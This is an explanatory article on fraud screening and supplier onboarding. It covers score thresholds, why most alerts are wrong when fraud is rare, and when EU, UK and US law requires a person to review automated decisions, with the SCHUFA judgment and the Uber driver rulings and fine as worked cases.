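# When a person must review automated decisions in fraud screening and supplier onboarding

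## How fraud checks and supplier onboarding reach a decision

Fraud screening checks payments, applications and accounts for signs of deception, usually before any money moves. Supplier onboarding is how an organisation decides whether to buy from a new company and pay its invoices. Software does much of the checking in both, and often decides the case too, approving a payment or rejecting an application without anyone reviewing it. A person gets involved only when the system escalates a case, which means sending it to someone who can decide it. When it should do so depends on what information the software uses, how often it errs, and how much harm its errors cause.

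### From data to a score

A fraud check starts with what the organisation knows about the event. For a card payment, this is the amount, the merchant, the device and the cardholder's recent spending. For a bank account application, it is the applicant's details and the history of their email address and phone number. A statistical model turns these facts into a fraud score, commonly a number between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more closely the event resembles past frauds.

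The score only ranks cases. The organisation chooses what happens at each score, usually by setting two cut-offs. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the common form, in which the system approves a case if its score S is at or below a lower limit λL, blocks it if S is at or above an upper limit λH, and sends the rest to an analyst. The range between the limits is the review band. A payment in this band is normally placed under a hold, a temporary block that lasts until the analyst decides.

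Some organisations never refuse automatically. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for screening bank account applications in which the model flags the highest-scoring fraction, human experts decide those, and the system accepts the rest. A person therefore makes every refusal, but nobody reviews the applications the system accepts, so any fraud the model doesn't flag gets through.

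An organisation learns late, if at all, whether its decision on a case was correct. Deng lists the usual sources of this information as investigations, disputes, chargebacks (a bank's reversal of a card payment after the customer complains) and police work. The decision also affects what the organisation can learn afterwards. An approved fraud tends to come to light when the victim complains, but blocking an honest payment may leave no sign of the error because the customer may go elsewhere. An organisation that estimates its error rate from its own complaint records is therefore using a skewed sample.

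### From an application to a payable supplier

In supplier onboarding, the buyer traditionally runs a series of checks, each against a different outside record, rather than relying on a single score. Any mismatch needs an explanation, which is often innocent.

| Check | What the buyer compares | An innocent cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The name, number and status on the application with the company register | The company trades under another name |
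| Tax number | The number with the tax authority's records | A typing error, or a new company still waiting for its number |
| Ownership | The declared beneficial owner (the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company) with registers and documents | A chain of holding companies in countries with closed registers |
| Sanctions lists | The names of the company, its directors and its owners with government lists | A shared name, or a different transliteration |
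| Bank account | The account holder's name with the supplier's | The supplier collects payment through a parent company |
| Adverse news | The same names with press and court reports | The article concerns a namesake |

Some of these comparisons produce a probability rather than a yes or no. *Centralize supplier onboarding with robust validation and enhanced third-party integration*, a product listing from the business-software company SAP, describes a duplicate check that estimates, as a percentage, how likely the applicant is to be in the buyer's records already. It also describes look-ups of tax numbers and of Dun & Bradstreet's commercial company data.

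If the checks pass, the buyer creates a supplier record with the supplier's name, tax number and bank account. The payment system then pays each approved invoice to that account. One approval can lead to years of payments, and the buyer does not normally repeat the checks for each invoice. A later change of bank details therefore carries as much risk as the original approval, because a clerk who edits the account number is in effect adding a new payee.

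### Rules, models and agents

The simplest automated check is a rule, such as "hold any first payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days". Anyone can read a rule and see why it fired, but a fraudster who works out this one can avoid it by waiting 31 days.

Statistical models learn patterns from past cases that someone has labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Alves and colleagues trained theirs on three months of artificial account applications generated from real records. They used LightGBM, a popular program that combines many small decision trees. Such a model can weigh dozens of weak signals together, but it returns a number without a reason that an applicant would recognise.

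Since 2025, companies have been adding agents built on large language models. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) contrasts these agents with scoring models, which compute a number from a fixed set of inputs. An agent can choose from a limited set of tools, look up the transaction, the scoring model's explanation, linked accounts and similar past cases, and then return a verdict with written reasons.

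Stripe, which processes $1.4 trillion in payments a year, uses agents to prepare compliance reviews for human analysts, who still make the final decision. ZenML's *Production-Grade AI Agents for Financial Compliance Review Automation* (2026), a summary of Stripe's own account, reports that analysts had been spending up to 80% of their time navigating fragmented systems. With the agents, the median handling time fell by 26%, and reviewers gave helpfulness ratings above 96%. Neither figure measures whether the decisions improved, and a reviewer can find a summary helpful even when it is misleading.

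*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents with more freedom, deployed to check the identity of new customers for a consumer-credit product. It reports that the agents complete about four in five cases automatically on the same day, whereas manual checks had taken several days. This is the builders' own account of their system, and the figure doesn't show how often the agents were wrong. The paper is more useful than most such accounts because it is open about failures. The agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it, because a superseded policy had stayed in the document store they consulted. The system logged the agents' actions, but nobody could trace the logs to the cases they belonged to. Internal audit found these faults after adversarial testing had missed them.

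Most of the evidence on supplier onboarding comes from vendors' statements. CPO Rising's *From Generative AI to Next-Gen Supplier Performance* (2025) describes SAP Ariba's plan for an agent that would validate certificates and insurance documents and check sanctions lists in seconds. A low-risk supplier would be ready in minutes, and a high-risk one would go to a fuller investigation. Coupa, a competitor, said in May 2026 that it was adding agents for risk monitoring and sanctions screening to its procurement software, according to TechSpective's *Coupa Is Betting Agentic AI Can Run Enterprise Procurement on Autopilot* (2026).

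Outsiders can't easily tell how well these systems work in live use. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Most gave the model a selective or supporting role around an existing fraud process. None reported clean figures for the time or dollar cost of a decision, or for calibration (whether, for example, about 30% of cases scored at 30% turn out to be fraudulent). Gabani worked alone and found little on ordinary bank fraud. Gabani also notes that firms struggle to publish such details without helping adversaries, so banks may well have better numbers than the public has seen.

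### Why most alerts are wrong when fraud is rare

Any method of raising alerts can produce false positives, where the system treats a legitimate case as fraud, and false negatives, where it treats a fraudulent case as legitimate. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are fraudulent.

Take 10,000 applicants of whom 1% are fraudulent, and a check that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

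| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are right, or about 15%. People often read "a 5% false-positive rate" as a promise that 5% of alerts are mistaken. The 5% is a share of the legitimate applicants, and there are 99 of those for every fraudster. With b for the base rate, c for the share of frauds caught and f for the share of legitimate cases wrongly flagged, the calculation is:

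share of alerts that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

If the same check were applied to a population with 10% fraud, two out of three alerts would be correct, but at 0.1% fraud, fewer than one in fifty would be. A vendor's success rate with one customer base is therefore a poor guide to its success rate with another, even if the software performs identically in both.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The check above classifies 94.95% of applicants correctly, but a system that approved every applicant would be correct 99% of the time.

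Real models can be weaker than this example. Alves and colleagues trained one that caught 57.9% of fraudulent applications at a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of applicants were fraudulent, only about one alert in ten would involve actual fraud. To reach that 5% rate, they had to set the cut-off at 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a flagged application could have a score close to 0.

The alerts are still informative. In the example, an applicant has a 1 in 100 chance of being a fraudster before the check, about 1 in 6.5 after an alert, and about 1 in 940 after a pass. An alert is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an application, but not to reject it.

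### What makes a decision high-stakes

An alert that is usually wrong does little harm if it only triggers a text message asking the cardholder to confirm a purchase, but it can do a great deal of harm if it closes an account. A decision is high-stakes if it could cause a large loss, affects someone's livelihood, is hard to undo, or leaves the affected party no real chance to contest it.

Losses from supplier impersonation can be large. From about 2013 to 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, obtained over $120 million from two American internet companies by posing as one of their hardware suppliers. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019), he incorporated a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian manufacturer that regularly did multimillion-dollar business with both victims, and he opened accounts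 in that name at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff then directed the victims to pay into those accounts the money they owed for genuine goods. The banks received forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain the transfers. CyberScoop identifies the manufacturer as Quanta and the victims as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million. The prosecutors' earlier release, *Lithuanian Man Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud*, put the total at over $100 million.

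Several of the checks in the onboarding table could have passed. A search of the Latvian register would have found a real company with the right name, the name on the bank accounts matched, and the debts were genuine. But the locations of the company and its banks did not fit the supplier that the buyers already knew. A system that only counted passed checks might well have paid.

This fraud is a form of business email compromise, which the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes as a scam, often run through a hijacked email account, against people and businesses that make legitimate transfers of funds. The latest official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It records losses of $3,046,598,558 from 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, or about $123,000 each, up from a total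 of $2.77 billion in 2024. As CyberScoop notes, the count covers only incidents that victims reported to the FBI, so the true sum is probably higher. The count also combines supplier fraud with other kinds, such as impostors tricking home buyers into wiring them money.

Transfers like these are hard to undo. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents of all fraud types, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. The frozen money equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion that complainants reported losing to all internet crime that year. Recovery can also depend on luck. A city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in April 2025, and its bank could recall the wire because an earlier victim's complaint had already led to a freeze on the same account.

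A hold on an honest payment is easier to reverse, since someone can release it the next morning. But releasing it does not undo the loss to a small supplier that needed the money for Friday's wages. The harm to individuals can be greater. Alves and colleagues point out that a wrongly refused applicant may be left with no bank account and no access to credit. They also point out that models trained on their data tend to raise more false alerts for people aged 50 and over.

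The chance to contest a decision can limit such harm if the person knows what to contest. Someone who is told only "application declined" cannot point out that the newspaper article was about another person with the same name. Fraud teams have a reason to say little, because explanations also help dishonest applicants get past the checks. In the Rimasauskas case, the real manufacturer was best placed to object, but it did not receive the emails.

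### Suppliers, platform sellers and bank customers

How someone can object to a decision, and under which rules, depends on their relationship with the organization that made it. A self-employed designer might invoice a company directly, sell templates through an online marketplace and hold a business bank account. Failing the same identity check would have different consequences in each of these relationships.

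When the designer is a supplier, the buyer is largely free to choose whom it buys from, within the limits of sanctions law, the contract and, for public bodies, procurement law. Most suppliers are companies, while legal protections against automated decisions generally apply to natural persons. But a sole trader is a natural person, so a system built for companies can trigger those protections without its developers noticing.

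When the designer sells through a platform, the platform controls both the designer's access to customers and the money those customers have paid. Stripe's *New features to help SaaS platforms manage risk and stay compliant* describes tools that let a platform block users automatically or hold the funds from a large sale until the return window closes. Trusted platforms can also give a user more time to complete a compliance task. Drivers and couriers who find work through an app are in a similar position, but a blocked account can end their income the same day. Platform terms, consumer-payment rules and, in some places, labour law apply to these decisions.

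The strictest rules apply when the designer is a bank's customer. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks and certain other firms to carry out customer due diligence, which means checking a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. A bank that cannot complete these checks may have to refuse the account. An ordinary manufacturer has no such general duty to check its suppliers, even if it uses the same terms and software. Banks also have heavier duties towards their customers than manufacturers have towards their suppliers. Guda and colleagues stress that a US lender that refuses credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered.

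## Which decisions the law requires a person to take

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Other EU laws set stricter rules for banks and work platforms. The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22, and the United States has no general federal equivalent.

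Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (official text on EUR-Lex) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. Whether the prohibition covers a decision depends on whom the decision affects, how seriously it affects them, and whether a person really takes it. An exception may still permit a decision that the prohibition covers.

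### Companies, sole traders and directors

The GDPR protects only natural persons. Recital 14, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, excludes data about a company as such, including its name, legal form and contact details. Article 22 therefore does not apply when software rejects a limited company because its tax number does not match the register. It may apply when the software rejects a sole trader for the same reason.

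It is less clear when Article 22 covers directors and beneficial owners. Their names, birth dates and sanctions matches are personal data even if the buyer collects them only to assess the company, but Article 22 applies only if the decision has a serious effect on the individual. If software rejects a manufacturer with 400 employees because its finance director shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, the director may lose nothing even though the manufacturer loses a contract. If the supplier is a consultant who works alone through her own limited company, she loses the income and can argue that the decision was really about her. Her argument is stronger if the buyer also adds her name to a list of suspected fraudsters that other firms consult. The regulation does not specify how far a decision about a company is a decision about its owner, so it is safer to treat one-person companies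 like sole traders.

A company that Article 22 does not cover may have rights under other laws. Article 57(6) of the EU's public procurement directive lets a bidder that a public body could exclude for misconduct offer evidence that it has since become reliable. The public body must then weigh that evidence, which is hard to do with a fixed rule.

Article 22 also does little to protect victims of fraud. The GDPR would not have required a person to check the payments to Rimasauskas before they went out. Many of the largest losses in supplier onboarding occur where the GDPR requires no such check, so the buyer has to decide for itself when a person should check.

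### How serious the effect must be

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or withdrawing a benefit. Recital 71 gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Refusing someone a bank account probably has a similarly significant effect. Texting a cardholder to confirm a purchase does not, and declining a single card payment usually doesn't either.

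How seriously a rejection affects a sole trader seeking work as a supplier depends largely on the buyer's share of the trader's income. Rejection by a supermarket chain is serious for a haulier who earns most of his income from it, but minor for a photographer with forty clients. The buyer's software rarely has this information, so a buyer that skips human review because it considers the effect minor needs some way to get it.

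Courts and regulators have applied Article 22 outside lending. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, an article on the marketing trade site PPC Land, mentions that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits. A temporary block can also be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, so a hold on a case awaiting review may be covered too.

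### When a score is already the decision

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment in practice and so appears to fall outside Article 22's prohibition. But the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023 left organisations much less room to avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score and leaving the decision to an employee.

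SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her a general explanation but withheld the details, and argued that the lender had taken the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

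The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no protection from the lender or the agency. The lender could point to the employee who signed the refusal, and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. The lender would also be unable to explain the score, because only the agency knew how it was calculated.

The same reasoning can apply to a company that sells fraud scores. If a bank refuses nearly everyone the vendor marks as high-risk, the vendor may be making the decisions, and it has no contract with the applicants that could justify those decisions. The rule doesn't cover a score for a limited company, but it may cover a score for a sole trader.

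Lawyers can disagree about how much room SCHUFA leaves for human judgment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads the test as whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide. On that reading, a capable reviewer who usually follows the score may not be enough. On a narrower reading, a lender does not draw strongly on a score if its staff examine the evidence afresh and happen to agree with it.

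Refusal rates can help show whether reviewers are assessing cases or merely agreeing with the automated check. In the earlier example, a check flagged 585 of 10,000 applicants, and only 90 of them were fraudsters. Suppose the bank's reviewers refuse 576 of the 585. Even if they catch all 90 fraudsters, they have also refused 486 honest people, which they could hardly do without following the score. A high refusal rate would be less suspicious if most alerts were correct, so an organisation also needs to know what share of alerts are correct.

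### The drivers Uber dismissed for alleged fraud

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud, and in it the court considered what human review must involve.

According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the ruling, Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour. Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, and that its internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. Uber told the drivers that its decision was final, and gave three of them no details of what they had supposedly done.

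The court found that Uber had dismissed those three drivers by solely automated means. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The court reached a different conclusion about the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

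TaxiPoint, a taxi-trade news site, reports that Uber took the decisions remotely at an office in Krakow and had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers, reports that the judges overturned the first-instance ruling on human involvement and said the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". One of its barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer, but an EU agency's summary, Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), describes the same finding.

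Designers can use the ruling to test a review process by asking whether the company could show what a reviewer did in a particular case. Uber had two reviewers and a written protocol, but these did not help it because it could not show what the reviewers had done in these cases. The fourth driver's interview was evidence of this kind, though an interview is not the only way to provide it. A national court's ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but a review in which the person receives only the software's output and a "confirm" button would probably fail the same test.

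The finding also determined what Uber had to tell the drivers. The court limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three judgments. Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people get round its fraud checks. The court rejected a complete refusal as disproportionate, since Uber could give partial information.

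In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal court's ruling in the cases of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. ADCU says Uber had supplied more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

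### The €824.99 million fine

The second Uber case involved no human review. On 21 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, announced a €824,990,000 fine for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

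The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch regulator handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

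CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's notice, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process as the main legal ground. It treats the effect as significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot work or earn. The fraud suspensions were all temporary, so the regulators evidently did not accept that the prospect of regaining the account made the effect minor.

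Uber disputes both the finding and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivation, including for low ratings, and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for that reason in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people the practice affected.

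Uber also told reporters that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to the Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped. This may affect the size of the fine, but it does not refute the finding that the violations took place.

Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The same article cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026. The amount may therefore change. For anyone designing fraud controls, the more important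 issue on appeal is whether a short automatic suspension that a person reviews afterwards breaks Article 22.

### The exceptions to Article 22

Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception depends on the word "necessary", which regulators interpret strictly in guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board. An organisation cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. A bank that receives 200,000 online applications a month can argue that its staff could not read them all, but a buyer that receives forty supplier applications a week would struggle to make that argument.

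The legal exception covers a fraud-screening decision only if a law that applies to the organisation expressly authorises the decision and protects the people concerned. Recital 71 mentions "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring" when it refers to such decisions, and organisations sometimes treat this as a general permission, but the recital does not itself authorise them. EU payment rules, for example, require payment firms to monitor transactions for signs of fraud. Whether that duty authorises software to close an account is open to argument.

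Consent is a poor basis for fraud checks. An applicant who cannot get an account any other way has not consented freely, and a fraudster could avoid the check by refusing.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent to justify an automated decision must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives the example of an insurer that sets a customer's contract terms by automated decision. The insurer can protect her interests by providing a phone line on which she can ask a human to reconsider. A phone line works less well for a driver who has lost a week's income by the time anyone answers.

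An extra restriction applies when software identifies a person by matching a face to a passport photograph, because this involves biometric data, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. Under Article 22(4), an organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An online bank that automatically refuses everyone who fails the face match therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone.

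### Stricter rules for banks and other regulated firms

From 10 July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering law will deal with automated decisions directly. Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation, published on EUR-Lex as Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, requires "meaningful human intervention" in a regulated firm's decisions to:

- start, refuse or continue a business relationship with a customer
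- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship
- increase or reduce the customer due diligence that it applies

The firm may still use automated systems, including AI, to make these decisions, but only with data it obtained through customer due diligence. Customers will be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities.

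The list in Article 76(5) includes acceptances as well as refusals, which calls into question the common design of approving low-risk applicants automatically and sending only doubtful ones to a person. The article does not specify whether a person must look at every approval. A bank could argue that it complies if its staff supervise the process and can step in. But the intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, which is hard to do for a case that nobody sees. The list also covers changes to due diligence, so software that moves a customer from standard to enhanced checks on its own may be making a decision that requires human intervention.

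Ordinary payments by an existing customer are not on the list, so a bank's software can still decline a suspicious card payment without falling under Article 76(5). The rule applies to firms with anti-money-laundering duties, such as banks, payment companies, crypto-asset services and estate agents, and it protects their customers, so it does not cover an ordinary buyer's suppliers. For example, Article 76(5) does not apply when a bank buys office furniture, but it would apply if the furniture maker opened an account at that bank, even though the furniture maker is a company.

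### Drivers, couriers and marketplace sellers

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR for people who find work through an app. Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The rule covers self-employed workers and makes no exception for suspected fraud. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

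If a rule required a human to take the suspension decision, the dispute over whether Uber's suspensions were serious enough would matter much less. The worker may then ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform has two weeks to reply with reasons.

An online marketplace for goods has a lighter duty. The Digital Services Act allows software to suspend a seller's account, but Article 20 requires the platform to offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Limited companies can use the system too, because the Act protects companies as well as people who use a platform.

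The same complaint system covers some onboarding decisions. Article 30 requires marketplaces to collect traders' contact details, payment account details, identification documents and, where relevant, company registration numbers. A trader can use the system if the marketplace refuses or suspends them over this information. For example, a designer who sells templates through a marketplace could have a failed identity check reconsidered under staff supervision, even if she trades through a limited company. Small and micro-sized platforms are mostly exempt.

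### Fraud detection under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems that organisations use, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR regulates their decisions. Under the Act, developers and users of AI systems have duties, including human oversight, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay is therefore high-risk, but one that screens the same applications for false identities may not be.

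The exception for fraud detection applies only to the entry on creditworthiness. Annex III also covers systems that monitor workers, including the self-employed, or inform decisions to end their contracts. A model that flags drivers for suspected fare fraud could fall under that entry. A public body's system for finding benefit fraud could fall under the entry on eligibility for public assistance. The entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be.

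High-risk status does not mean that a person must take every decision. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that Article 22 of the GDPR has so far not addressed this problem. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Neither the delay nor the fraud exception affects Article 22, which already applies.

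### The proposal to relax Article 22

The amending law on AI was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part of the package would rewrite Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of conditions under which organisations may take one. It would also clarify that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

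Under this change, the bank with 200,000 applications would no longer have to show that its staff could not cope, and the buyer with forty might also meet the necessity test. Supporters can argue that the present test is too uncertain for firms to plan around. Opponents can reply that "necessary" loses most of its meaning if it includes anything an organisation prefers to automate.

PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. That may be true of the suspensions, but Uber would still have had to show that suspending drivers was necessary for its contracts with them, offer human intervention, and inform the drivers properly.

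The proposed change is not yet law, so an organisation that designs its process around it is taking a risk. The law firm Mills & Reeve's article *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (4 November 2026) still describes the original right and its three exceptions as the EU rule.

### The United Kingdom

The UK made a similar change on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now take a solely automated decision with a significant effect if it has a lawful basis for using the data and puts safeguards in place. It must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

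Mills & Reeve explain that an organisation can now rely on its legitimate interests as the lawful basis for these decisions, which the EU rule does not allow. The firm adds that this would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal in the UK, because the safeguards would still have applied.

In fraud screening, decisions that use biometric or other sensitive data remain subject to restrictions similar to the EU's. The 2025 Act also created a simpler legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers the prevention of crime and does not require an organisation to weigh its interests against the individual's, but Article 22B prevents organisations from relying on it for solely automated decisions with significant effects. A fraud team that uses this basis to analyse data must still weigh those interests to justify an automatic refusal.

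Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has long advised that a process is not solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the automated result before applying it to the individual. If a person only enters the data, the decision is still solely automated. The ICO wrote this guidance for the old Article 22, so organisations should check which version is current before relying on it. Ministers can further define meaningful involvement by regulation.

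### The United States

No general federal law gives Americans the right to have a person make or review a decision. Some sector-specific laws require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit and let people dispute errors in their credit reports, but neither rule requires a human to make the original decision. According to PPC Land, a proposed federal law, the SECURE Data Act, would require disclosure and an opt-out for profiling used in decisions on healthcare, housing or employment. The listed examples do not include bank accounts or suppliers.

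California has the most relevant state rules. Regulations under its consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, people in making significant decisions, including those about financial services, employment and independent contracting. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people in advance, explain how the technology reached a decision if someone asks, and generally let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

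Technology does not substantially replace human decision-making if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European idea of meaningful involvement, although it does not mention time. The privacy law also exempts much of the personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so the rules may not cover a bank's fraud screening even though they cover a gig-work platform's.

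### Who gains from a permissive rule

Under a permissive rule like the UK's, software can refuse an applicant first, and a person reviews the case only if the applicant complains. Suppose the system in the earlier example refuses all 585 flagged applicants, one in five complains, and each review takes ten minutes and always reaches the right answer.

| | Person reviews every alert first | Person reviews only complaints |
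|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 585 | 117 |
| Staff time | 97.5 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Honest applicants wrongly refused after review | 0 | 396 |

The organisation saves 78 hours, and 396 honest people remain refused because they did not complain. These figures are invented, but the problem does not depend on them, because a right to complain helps only those who use it. PPC Land cites a survey in the Netherlands in which almost 40% of people were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in.

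Supporters of a permissive rule can argue that speed helps people, since honest applicants whom the system approves get their accounts sooner and automatic blocks can stop a theft before an analyst opens the case. They can also argue that compulsory review often protects nobody, and the appeal court's view of Uber's reviewers supports this. A good complaint process may be more useful than having two employees confirm whatever the software found, because the person who complains brings new information, such as proof that a road closure caused a detour.

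*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) also argues that people are often unable to perform the oversight that laws expect of them, and that such laws can make faulty systems look acceptable. But this criticism applies to permissive rules too. Of the 19 policies the paper examines that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 include a right to human intervention, so they also rely on a person to correct mistakes.

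Opponents of a permissive rule object mainly to the timing, since a driver who wins a complaint after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income. They can also argue that the people least able to complain, such as those who do not speak the language well, are likely to suffer most of the uncorrected errors. This argument is strongest for decisions that cut off someone's income or access to banking, and weakest for a payment that the customer can confirm by text a minute later. However, warning a real fraudster before blocking the account may give him time to empty it.

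The table below sets out the main duties. It assumes that no special national rule applies.

| Decision | Where | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a limited company as a supplier | EU, UK, US | No general duty, but public buyers must follow procurement law, and a one-person company's owner may have a claim in the EU or UK |
| Reject a sole trader as a supplier | EU | Yes if the effect is significant, unless an exception applies |
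| Reject a sole trader as a supplier | UK | No, but the trader can obtain human intervention if the effect is significant |
| Refuse an individual's bank account | EU, until 9 July 2027 | Yes, unless an Article 22 exception applies |
| Accept or refuse a customer of a bank or other regulated firm | EU, from 10 July 2027 | Meaningful human intervention required, including for companies |
| Refuse an individual's bank account | UK | No, but the applicant can obtain human intervention and contest the refusal |
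| Refuse an individual's bank account | US | No general federal duty |
| Suspend a driver's or courier's account | EU | Yes, under the national laws due by 2 December 2026, and often already under Article 22 |
| Suspend a driver's or courier's account | California | No, but from 1 January 2027 the worker can generally opt out of automation or appeal to a person |
| Suspend or refuse a marketplace seller | EU | Not at first for a company, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint; Article 22 may also protect a sole trader |

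## Where to set the line between automatic decisions and review

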